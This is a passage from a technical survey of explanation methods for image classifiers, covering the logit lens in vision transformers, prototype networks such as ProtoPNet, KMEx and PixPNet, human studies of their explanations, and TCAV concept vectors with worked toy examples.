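Researchers can also apply class vectors before the last layer. This is easiest in a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into square patches and passes one feature vector per patch, called a token, through a series of blocks. Each block mixes information between tokens in a step called attention. Most of these networks also have a class token, which is not tied to any patch, and the last layer computes the class scores from that token alone. But all tokens have the same number of entries in every block, so researchers can take the dot product of any token with every class vector and see which class scores highest. This method, called the *logit lens*, comes from research on language models.

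Training usually applies the class vectors only to the final class token, so it isn't obvious that the result should mean anything. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig tested whether it does in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023), using seven transformers, most of them trained to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In ViT-B/32, the simplest of them, the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of the patch tokens in the last block, compared with about 0.1% by chance. In every network, the correct class also rose in the ranking, on average, from the early blocks to the late ones.

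The lowest rate, 52.09%, came from a network that averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token, even though this design is the closest to the one in Boubekki and Clemmensen's theorem. The theorem guarantees only that the patch scores average to the score of the whole picture, so no single patch has to favour the winning class.

Vilas and colleagues also found that ViT-B/32 classified only 81.71% of the pictures correctly, but in 95.58% of them at least one patch token ranked the correct class first. They conclude that misclassified pictures still contain information about the right answer. That is probably true, but the test is easy to pass, because each picture has dozens of patches and only one has to rank the correct class first.

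Their next experiments show that a patch's reading may depend little on its own pixels. When they stopped the patch tokens from using information from one another, the rate in ViT-B/32 fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is about chance. They also removed either the patches showing the object or those showing its surroundings, and measured the rate among the remaining patches.

| Patches measured | Whole picture | With the other patches removed |
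|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Surroundings | 56.24% | 38.68% |

So a network can rank "zebra" first for a patch of grass even when its input includes no part of the zebra. This makes class readings a good way to detect that a network relies on context, as the wolf classifier did. But a patch with a high zebra score often shows no part of a zebra.

Vilas and colleagues use the class vectors to find out which patches matter to the decision. They apply the vectors to the class token at each block and calculate how much the reading for a chosen class would improve if the class token gave more weight to each patch. The user can choose any class, so when the network mistook an impala for an ibex, they drew a map for each animal. When they removed patches starting with the least important, ViT-B/32 lost no accuracy until about 60% were gone. An established method did slightly better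 on the same removal tests.

They compared this with linear probes, small classifiers trained separately to predict the class from a layer's tokens. The probes were often more accurate at inner layers, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches affected the network's decision. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, just as we could detect water from the toy classifier's third coordinate even though its weight for zebra is 0. Class vectors are less prone to this problem because the network uses them to choose a class.

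Vilas and colleagues also applied class vectors to the network's weights to see which classes an internal component promotes. One component of ViT-B/32 most strongly promotes racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball, which suggests ball games. One in a related network promotes guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster and catamaran. This component may have something to do with small furry animals, but "small furry animal" isn't one of the classes, and it's unclear how catamaran fits.

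*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses these readings to compare a transformer before and after extra training on heavily blurred pictures. The training raised its accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. Gao and colleagues applied the last layer to the class token at every block. Among pictures for which the correct class ranked first at some block, it did so at an earlier block after the extra training. The retrained networks pulled ahead in the middle-to-late blocks, which might help to locate the improvement, but Gao and colleagues say that establishing a mechanism there would take further work.

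*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Encoded but Unused* (2026) apply the method to models that handle both images and text. The method can then label a patch with any word in the model's vocabulary, such as "cat" or "bottle", instead of only classes from a fixed list. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that, in language models, the method shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses, and that later layers can overwrite a word that ranked first earlier. This warning applies equally to images.

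### "Zebra, because the zebra score was highest"

Telling someone that an image was classified as a zebra because the zebra score was highest teaches them nothing, since it only applies the network's rule of choosing the class with the highest score. The answer is perfectly faithful, but it would be just as true if the network had learned to recognise grass, or if its weights were random and "zebra" happened to score highest. The same objection could apply to every explanation that uses the classifier's own categories.

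Boubekki and Clemmensen's theorem is open to the same complaint. It holds for any weights, so even an untrained network counts as a self-explainable model, and that label can't be evidence that anyone understands the network. Calling (2, 1, 0) the "zebra prototype" doesn't help anyone understand it either, because the name comes only from the vector's place in the list of outputs. Boubekki and Clemmensen accept that class vectors make unsatisfactory prototypes, but for a different reason, which is that the vectors represent the data badly.

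One reply is that a class activation map doesn't just restate the class score, because it breaks the score down by patch. A zebra score of 4 could be the average of patch scores of 8, 6, 2 and 0, of four 4s, or of one 16 and three 0s, and the score alone doesn't show which. But the map adds only location. The word "zebra" identifies the score being divided up, and we still have to guess what about a high-scoring patch mattered, as with LIME's superpixels.

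A breakdown by layer also gives information that the output doesn't. Vilas and colleagues found, for example, that attention steps make weak changes toward the correct class in many patches, while the transformer's other main type of layer makes stronger changes near the end. This is useful to someone who studies or repairs networks, but learning that "zebra" became the highest-scoring class in the ninth block doesn't much help a person who wants to know why the network classified this animal as a zebra.

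Comparing the class with a rival is the most promising of these replies. People often want to know why an image was classified as a zebra rather than a horse, and the comparison can reverse the conclusion drawn from a single map, as it does for patch 3. It also avoids the problem of the shared vector, since anything added to both class vectors cancels out.

Hoarau and colleagues use this comparison to prove which coordinates are sufficient for a decision. They subtract each other class's vector from the predicted class's vector, then look for a set of coordinates that guarantees the decision against every other class, whatever values the remaining coordinates take. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any coordinate breaks the guarantee. In the toy classifier, zebra minus horse is (3, −1, −1). Suppose each averaged coordinate always lies between 0 and 2. If the first is 1.5 and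 the others take their worst value, 2, zebra still scores higher than horse by 4.5 − 2 − 2 = 0.5. The first coordinate is therefore enough by itself.

The guarantee depends on that upper limit. If the coordinates could reach 4, we would need all three to guarantee the verdict. Many modern networks set no upper limit, and for these Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating one from samples, which gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. A picture can also have several minimal sets, and which one their program finds depends on the order in which it tries to remove coordinates.

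Even with the strict guarantee, we have proved only that coordinate 1 determined the label "zebra". We don't know what coordinate 1 represents. Hoarau and colleagues deliberately define a concept as whatever activates a coordinate, whether or not people can understand it, and then trace the chosen coordinates back to a heatmap on the picture. The user again sees where the evidence was but has to work out what it was.

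### A simple sum of things nobody can read

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, explain why the last layer is so tempting and so unhelpful. They want the parts of an explanation to come before the prediction and to produce it directly through a simple operation, a condition they call "immediate precedence". They also want every feature in the explanation to be unambiguous to people. The last layer does very well on the first requirement. Its score for a class is

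y = a + Σ π_d · h_d(x),

where h_d(x) is coordinate d of the feature vector, π_d is its weight in the class vector, and a is a constant. Nothing could be easier to follow than a weighted sum. But the last layer fails the second requirement, because nobody knows what the coordinates mean. In their view, a neural network is therefore hard to read because of its features, and not because of the form of its final calculation.

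This seems right, and it explains why the class's name helps so little. The name applies to y, which the reader already has, but the terms of the sum have no names. If people could read the features, the weights in the class vector would be a good explanation, since they would show how many points the class gives for stripes or a mane. Lobet and Chiaromonte doubt that researchers can label learned features consistently enough for this.

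Their networks, called PiNets, keep the sum but replace the features. They compute new weights π(x) for each picture and multiply them by features that the designer chose in advance, such as pixels. Pixels have the drawbacks that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola described, but each has a known location in the picture. In a simpler version, the network ignores the pixel values and adds up the weights. A class activation map has essentially this form, since the class score is the average of the patch scores.

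The PiNets also show that an exact sum does not guarantee a useful explanation. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained them to say whether a picture contained a triangle among other simple shapes. Some networks had a badly chosen decoder, the part that lays out the weights over the picture. These networks were highly accurate, and each prediction was computed from the weights on the map, but the maps looked random. The networks had worked out the answer earlier and passed it through the map. When Lobet and Chiaromonte masked the pictures with these maps and ran the networks again, accuracy fell sharply. With a better decoder, the maps picked out the triangles, although nobody had told the networks where the triangles were.

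The patch scores in a class activation map also have to add up to the class score, however they are arranged, so their sum is no evidence that the highlighted patches are informative. That evidence has to come from experiments, such as removing patches or, as Colin and colleagues did, asking people to predict the classifier's output.

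## Prototypes: explaining by resemblance to training images

If nobody can name the terms that add up to a class score, it may help to give each term a picture instead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) on this idea in *This Looks Like That*. Its units are prototypes, each taken from a patch of a training photograph. ProtoPNet might classify a bird as a red-bellied woodpecker because its head looks like the head in one training photograph and its wing looks like the wing in another. Chen and colleagues compare this to how ornithologists and radiologists explain their judgements.

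Prototypes could supply some of the information that heatmaps leave out, because the reader also sees a patch from a training image and can look for what it has in common with the patch in the image being classified.

### How ProtoPNet scores a picture

ProtoPNet's *encoder*, the layers that compute feature vectors, turns a photograph into a grid of seven by seven feature vectors. Each class has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species of CUB-200. For each prototype, the network finds the nearest of the 49 feature vectors and converts the distance d between them into a similarity:

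log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when d is zero. The similarity is highest for an exact match and falls toward zero as the distance grows. Each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities.

Suppose the toy classifier has one zebra prototype, (4, 0, 0), from patch 1 of our photograph, and one horse prototype, (0, 3, 0), from another photograph. With ε = 0.0001, the similarities are as follows.

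| Patch | Feature vector | d² to zebra prototype | Similarity | d² to horse prototype | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 0 | 9.21 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 0) | 8 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | (0, 2, 0) | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 2) | 20 | 0.05 | 13 | 0.07 |

The network keeps only the best match score for each prototype, 9.21 and 0.69. If each class gives its own prototype a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, these are also the class scores, and the network classifies the picture as a zebra. Patch 2 had the second-highest zebra score under the class vector but now contributes nothing.

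A similarity of 9.21 requires an exact match, which a new photograph will almost never provide. In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392. With the same ε, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. Such small distances are possible because ProtoPNet, unlike the toy example, keeps every coordinate between 0 and 1.

### How a prototype becomes a training patch

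Training has three stages, which Chen and colleagues can repeat.

1. They train the encoder and the prototypes together. As well as penalising wrong classifications, they reward the network when some patch of each picture is close to a prototype of its own class, and when all its patches are far from the prototypes of other classes. The final weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for the rest.
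2. They move each prototype onto the nearest feature vector from a training picture of its class. The prototype now equals the feature vector of a real patch, so people can look at the photograph it came from.
3. They retrain only the final weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights for other classes' prototypes toward zero. This discourages explanations such as "it is a horse because it doesn't look like a zebra".

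The second stage could damage the classifier, since it changes vectors that training has just tuned. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class has a large enough lead. But with ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of almost 14 points even in the best case, so the proof covers only very confident predictions.

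*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by design. They make the explanation faithful in a way that LIME's is not, because the similarities in ProtoPNet's explanation are the numbers that the network adds up. The design can't establish whether the prototypes are meaningful, because that depends on the images and how people interpret them.

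### Cluster centres on a frozen network

ProtoPNet requires training a special network. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) introduces KMEx, a method that takes a trained classifier, leaves its encoder unchanged and replaces only the last layer. For each class, KMEx takes the averaged feature vector of each training picture and clusters these vectors with k-means, which alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its vectors. The centres become the prototypes, and a new picture gets the class of the nearest one. The theorem about class vectors, by contrast, finds prototypes in the existing last layer.

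Suppose the zebra training pictures form two clusters with centres (1.6, 1, 0.4) and (3, 0.5, 0), while the horse pictures have a single centre at (0.2, 2, 1.5). The squared distances from our photograph's average, (1.5, 1, 0.5), to these centres are 0.02, 2.75 and 3.69. The first centre is the nearest, so the classifier labels the photograph a zebra. The user sees the training photographs nearest that centre. If they all show herds, she may conclude that the photograph resembles pictures of herds, but k-means doesn't produce that description.

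A centre is an average that usually matches no actual photograph, so the pictures shown for it only approximate it. KMEx also compares whole pictures, so Gautam and colleagues need a separate heatmap method to show which areas made a picture similar to its prototype.

KMEx's accuracy was within 0.3 points of the original network's on seven image datasets. However, Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that KMEx produces a different model. The two models can disagree about particular images even when they are equally accurate, and in those cases the prototypes explain only the KMEx model's answer.

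Gautam and colleagues also found that many of ProtoPNet's prototypes were never the closest prototype to any training image: 61% for handwritten digits and about 70% for photographs of celebrities. KMEx had no such prototypes. They argue that these "ghosted" prototypes give a false impression of which concepts the model needs. That criticism is too harsh on ProtoPNet, because it scores each class by adding up similarities to many prototypes, so a prototype that is never the closest can still affect the score.

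### What the prototypes cost, and how close they are

Boubekki and Clemmensen compared the two methods using a ResNet34 on CUB-200. The k-means cosines below are for five prototypes per class.

| Model | Test accuracy | Cosine with the class's own pictures | Cosine with all other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network (class vectors) | 79.1% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| k-means prototypes | 78.6% | 0.87 | 0.45 |
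| ProtoPNet | 66.4% | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The k-means prototypes reduce accuracy by only half a percentage point. They can also be used with patches. When Boubekki and Clemmensen clustered the feature vectors of patches and counted each patch as a vote for the class of its nearest centre, accuracy was 75.2%. Adding features from earlier layers gave more detailed maps but reduced accuracy to 52.8%.

ProtoPNet's loss of almost 13 points probably overstates how much its prototypes reduce accuracy. Using the same type of network on photographs cropped to the bird, Chen and colleagues reported 79.2% accuracy for ProtoPNet and 82.3% without prototypes. ProtoPNet's results also seem to vary a lot with the training set-up. On STL10, Gautam and colleagues measured 88.1% for a version that compares whole images, while Boubekki and Clemmensen measured 72.7%. Boubekki helped to develop KMEx, so an independent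 comparison would be useful.

The cosines in the last row are more troubling, because ProtoPNet's prototypes point in almost the same direction as images of their own class but are almost as close to images of every other class. On handwritten digits, both cosines round to 1.00. Boubekki and Clemmensen attribute this to the way ProtoPNet trains its encoder and prototypes together. The similarity may be partly due to ProtoPNet keeping every coordinate between 0 and 1, since vectors whose coordinates are all near 0.5 point in nearly the same direction.

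A network can still classify well under these conditions because its similarity formula magnifies small differences in distance. Squared distances of 0.001 and 0.01 give similarities of about 6.8 and 4.6, a large gap in the final sum. But a user who reads "this looks like that" will probably assume that other species look different, when by distance they look nearly the same.

### The patch on display and the pixels behind the score

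ProtoPNet measures similarity between feature vectors but shows the user pieces of photographs. To select each piece, Chen and colleagues enlarge the seven-by-seven grid of similarities to the size of the picture and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. This method treats each feature vector as a summary of the pixels at its place in the grid.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is wrong for the networks in use. A feature vector's *receptive field* is the set of pixels that can affect it. In most of the networks used for ProtoPNet and its successors, the average receptive field was the entire picture, and the lowest average was about 70% of it. As with class activation maps, pixels outside the rectangle may therefore have affected the similarity. The same is true of pixels outside the patch that represents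 the prototype.

Carmichael and colleagues' own model, PixPNet, addresses this by using only the earlier layers of a network, whose receptive fields are smaller, and by calculating each receptive field exactly. It draws the map from these fields, giving each pixel the highest similarity among the feature vectors that the pixel can affect. PixPNet also replaces the final weights with a plain sum of each class's ten similarities. By Carmichael and colleagues' count, this reduces an explanation for a bird from 4,000 numbers to ten.

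To test the maps, they started with an image of random noise and restored the real pixels one at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. With a good map, the similarity should return to its original level after only a few pixels. The table gives results for three versions of PixPNet, each with the old and new ways of drawing the map.

| Network and last layer used | Average receptive field | Test accuracy | Pixels needed, old map | Pixels needed, new map |
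|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 92.9% | 43.4% |

The new maps are clearly better, although the percentages exaggerate the difference, because the old maps often recover most of the similarity early and then need many more pixels for the rest. A measure that averages over the whole process gives 0.97 for the new map and 0.88 for the old one in the first row. A small receptive field also lowers accuracy, by about five points between the last row and the first. Carmichael and colleagues' most accurate version reached 81.8%, but its receptive field covers the whole picture, so it doesn't solve the problem they identified.

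With a large receptive field, distant pixels *can* affect a similarity, but the network might still rely mainly on nearby ones. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) proposes training the network to do so. Each training image goes through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and the loss penalizes changes in the similarity. The network can then keep its deeper layers, but the penalty only discourages influence from outside the region, whereas a small receptive field rules it out.

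Even when the location is right, people may not be able to see the similarity. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that specially crafted noise or JPEG compression artefacts could mislead ProtoPNet's comparisons. The network can therefore rate two patches as dissimilar even when they look alike to a person.

### Whether people see the same resemblance

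In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet, as part of a comparison of four explanation methods. They recruited 950 people online, 50 for each of 19 studies. For ProtoPNet, participants saw photographs of birds along with the prototypes and the image regions matched to them, and rated how similar each pair was. The researchers hid the species names so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

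In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the class they thought was correct.

| Task with ProtoPNet | Participants' accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a prediction that was correct | 73.2% | 50% |
| Judging a prediction that was wrong | 46.4% | 50% |
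| Choosing among four classes | 54.5% | 25% |

Participants thus accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, which suggests that an explanation makes a prediction more believable whether or not the prediction is right. They did better with four explanations side by side, but the ProtoPNet version of this task used only pictures that the network had classified correctly. On such pictures, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps chose correctly 71.2% of the time, so prototypes had no obvious advantage over heatmaps. When the network was wrong, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, about chance.

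People's similarity ratings did not match ProtoPNet's. The rank correlation between them, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was significantly different from zero. For ProtoTree, a related model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation was 0.06. The ProtoPNet figures are weak evidence on their own, because p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 for correlations of that size imply only about ten data points.

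Participants also said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, on average by 6.2 points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. By that standard, they would accept the accuracy loss that Chen and colleagues reported, but not the one Boubekki and Clemmensen measured.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for testing only two prototype models on one dataset, for relying on fine-grained ratings that people interpret differently, and for using ProtoPNet's misleading rectangles. They tested six prototype models on images of birds, cars, and cats and dogs, and outlined the exact areas with high similarity. Participants compared explanations in pairs and could accept one, both or neither.

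They found 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes acceptable as identifying parts of the subject, but judged the prototype and the matching region to be similar in only 40.4% of cases. The highest figure among the six models was TesNet's 43.0%. This supports HIVE's finding with better evidence. As with class vectors, the network only has to tell the classes apart, and Davoodi and colleagues note that a poor match can be enough for that. One version of TesNet with a single prototype for each of seven classes was about 88% accurate, although its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

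In a third experiment, participants saw ProtoPNet's ten strongest prototypes for a picture and predicted the model's classification correctly 96% of the time. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, so participants could choose the number that appeared most often near the top without looking at the birds. They probably did, since most of the matches didn't look alike to them. The result shows that the model's final sum is easy to follow, but it is little evidence about whether the prototypes mean anything to people. Participants were right only 49% of the time for ProtoPool, whose prototypes can belong to several classes at once.

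Newer studies test the resemblance more directly. In *DisParQ* (2026), participants see a prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and choose the region that matches the prototype, or none of them. The correct answer is the region where the model finds the prototype, so adding up class numbers doesn't help. *ProDG* (2026) has participants rate how similar a computer-generated prototype is to an image, and choose which of several explanations fits the image best. Participants were less accurate on birds than on everyday objects, probably because the bird species look so alike.

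Users can also repair the prototypes. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), when a user finds that a prototype matches two kinds of patch, they sort the patches into two groups. The system then splits the prototype in two, and the user judges whether the new prototypes are more consistent. This could make prototypes easier to understand, but a consistent set of patches may still share several properties, such as a colour and a shape.

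## Named concepts as directions: the TCAV method

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, starts from a specific property, whereas a prototype leaves the reader to guess which property of a training picture mattered. The user chooses a concept such as "striped", supplies pictures of it, and tests whether the network's zebra score would rise if its feature vectors moved toward those of the pictures. The network needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes.

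### From example pictures to a score

1. The user collects pictures that show the concept and a second set of random pictures. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept, from an image search engine.
2. The network computes a feature vector f(x) for each picture x at a chosen layer. If the layer produces a grid of vectors, TCAV joins them into one long list.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. It looks for a vector v and a constant b that make v · f(x) + b positive for the concept pictures and negative for the random ones. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary, and v is the boundary's normal, which points straight across it toward the concept pictures. Scaled to length 1, v is the *concept vector*.
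4. For each picture of class k, TCAV computes how quickly the class score changes as the feature vector moves along v. If h_k is the part of the network that turns f(x) into the score for class k, this rate is the directional derivative

   S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_k(f(x) + εv) − h_k(f(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v.

   The gradient ∇h_k lists how much the score changes per unit of each coordinate.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the derivative is positive:

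   TCAV = (pictures of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all pictures of class k).

Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a result only if a t-test shows that the mean score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect from a meaningless direction. For s runs with mean m and standard deviation d, the test statistic is t = (m − 0.5) / (d / √s). *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors.

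With 500 runs, very small effects can pass the significance test. A mean TCAV score of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives t ≈ 3.4, which is highly significant, although the concept raises the class score for barely more than half of the pictures. The runs also differ only in their random pictures, so if every "striped" picture happens to show grass, all 500 vectors will partly represent grass, and the test won't detect it.

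### Why the last layer can only give 0 or 1

Suppose the concept vector for "striped" in the toy classifier is (1, 0, 0). At the last layer, each class score is the dot product of the activation vector and the class vector, so the gradient is the class vector.

| Class | Class vector | Derivative along "striped" | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Horse | (−1, 2, 1) | −1 | 0 |

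This calculation doesn't depend on the picture. The derivative for zebra is 2 for our photograph, for a zebra in fog and for an empty beach, so counting the pictures with a positive derivative adds no information. The TCAV score is 1 if the dot product of the class vector and the concept vector is positive, and 0 otherwise. An average score of 0.7 over many runs at this layer means that 70% of the concept vectors had a positive dot product with the class vector, not that stripes matter for 70% of zebras.

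The derivative can vary between pictures only if a nonlinear step lies between the chosen layer and the class score. Suppose an earlier layer records stripes and grass separately, and the network computes the first coordinate as stripes minus grass, or 0 if that is negative. For a photograph with stripes at 3 and grass at 1, the derivative of the zebra score with respect to stripes is 2. With stripes at 1 and grass at 3, the first coordinate stays at 0 when stripes increase slightly, so the derivative is 0. If eight of ten zebra photographs are like the first and the other two are like the second, the TCAV score is 0.8.

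A concept may be harder to find at an earlier layer, so an earlier layer isn't automatically better. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could recognise colours at every layer, but recognised objects and people better at later ones. The meaning of a concept vector also changes between layers. Nicolson and colleagues call two concept vectors consistent if adding one at the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the other at the later layer. In the grass example, consistency fails because one extra unit of stripes raises the later coordinate by 1 in some photographs and leaves it unchanged in others, and no single vector at the later layer can reproduce both effects. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing scores at several layers, which seems sensible as long as the analyst reports all the scores, not only those that match expectations.

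### Zebras, captions and diabetic eyes

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two standard ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found that "striped" mattered for zebras and "red" for fire engines. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras, but its vectors failed the significance test, and "striped" scored highest among the vectors that passed. They also found unwelcome associations, such as a strong link between "female" and the class "apron".

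Many of these results use *relative* concept vectors, which come from contrasting pictures of one concept with pictures of similar concepts instead of random pictures. A relative score for "striped" measures whether stripes count towards "zebra" more than dots or zigzags do. It doesn't compare stripes with a mane or dry grass, because the comparison pictures didn't include those.

To check the method against an approximate known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. In one training set, the caption always matched the class. In the others, they replaced some of the captions with random words, with a different probability for each set. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network should do worse the more it had relied on the captions instead of the objects.

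The test showed that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This is good evidence for TCAV, since removing a caption directly tests whether the network depends on it. But separate examples of captions and cucumbers are easy to collect, unlike separate examples of stripes and the things that usually have them.

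They also showed heatmaps of the same networks to 50 people online, who judged how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This counts seriously against heatmaps, but it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because nobody in the study saw a TCAV score.

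The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the concepts doctors look for scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For level 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 scored fairly high. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and this score suggested a possible cause. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight. A heatmap might have marked the aneurysms, but the reader would have had to recognise them and check many eyes to see a pattern.

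### Readable, influential and used

People often describe a high TCAV score by saying that the network "uses" the concept. This runs together three claims that need different evidence.

- The concept is **readable** from a layer if a classifier can detect it from the feature vectors there. The evidence is the classifier's accuracy on new pictures.
- The concept is **influential** if moving the feature vector along the concept vector changes the class score. The evidence is the directional derivative.
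- The network **uses** the concept on a picture if the concept's presence there helped to produce the score. The evidence has to come from changing the picture, or from tracing how the concept contributed.

In the toy classifier, for example, water is readable but has no influence on the zebra score. Stripes are influential even in a picture that has none. A picture with the average (0, 2, 1) has no stripes, so they contribute nothing to its zebra score of 2, but the derivative with respect to stripes is still 2.

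A network can also use a concept whose derivative is zero. Suppose it caps the stripe coordinate at 2. A boldly striped zebra reaches the cap, so slightly more stripes wouldn't change the zebra score, and the derivative is 0. TCAV would count this animal as one for which stripes don't matter, even though they contribute 2 × 2 = 4 points to the score and painting over them would remove those points.

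Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept for its prediction, and say that the sensitivity scores measure the second. That claim is too strong, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change that may not correspond to any real picture. In the caption experiment, by contrast, Kim and colleagues had removed the captions, so they could say that the networks used the cab.

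### What else a concept vector picks up

All three claims also assume that the vector represents the concept. Suppose the user's striped pictures show deckchairs by the sea, with an average feature vector of (2, 1, 3), while random pictures average (1, 1, 1). A common shortcut takes the difference between the two averages as the concept vector, here (1, 0, 2). Its dot product with the horse vector is −1 + 2 = 1, so the TCAV score of "striped" for horses rises from 0 to 1. The score changes even though the network is the same, because the "striped" vector now partly represents water.

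Nicolson and colleagues call this *entanglement*. They found that it made a TCAV analysis of a skin cancer classifier uninterpretable, and that the choice of pictures without the concept could substantially change what the vector meant. A concept vector can also depend on position, so that it means "stripes on the left" if the example pictures have stripes there. Kim and colleagues had already found a similar effect when they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO" and pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs wear pinstriped suits.

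In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed that a classifier's accuracy reveals little about this problem. For each of 148 objects, such as cars and horses, they trained a linear classifier on ResNet50 feature vectors from 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then collected pictures without the object that this classifier wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to separate these mistakes from other pictures without the object. None of the second classifier's training pictures showed the object.

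| | Trained on the object | Trained on the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at detecting the object | 81% | 74% |
| Accuracy by guessing | 50% | 50% |

The two vectors had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a large part of an ordinary concept vector's accuracy comes from things that accompany the concept. The experiment probably overstates this a little, because the first classifier, which had seen the object, chose the second one's training pictures. Some of those pictures may also have contained things that look like the object, such as a van for "car". Still, if accuracy is to serve as evidence that a vector means "car", a classifier that has never seen a car should not come within seven points of one that has.

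Pictures generated to match the "car" vector also contained roads and vegetation. The "building" vector often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because it was detecting sky. Vectors trained on outlines of the object, rather than just its presence in the picture, responded more to the object itself. However, someone has to draw the outlines, which makes the method less convenient than standard TCAV.

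They also computed TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The scores were about 0.7 for dog breeds and mostly near 0.5 for other classes, so the vectors captured something about dogs. But at several late layers the dog breeds did not stand out, although concepts generally become easier to detect at later layers. So a layer where a classifier detects dogs easily is not necessarily a good layer for TCAV.

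### Different pictures, different explanations

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations stay the same when different pictures define the concepts, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained one ResNet18, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, using two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103). They compared three methods: TCAV's concept vectors; NetDissect, which names single coordinates; and a simple baseline that predicts the network's answer from the concepts people have marked in a picture. Some of the baseline's most important concepts are shown below.

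| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why a dog helps explain a corn field in one column but not the other. NetDissect gave very different names to about half of the 123 coordinates it labelled with both collections. For example, it labelled one coordinate "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

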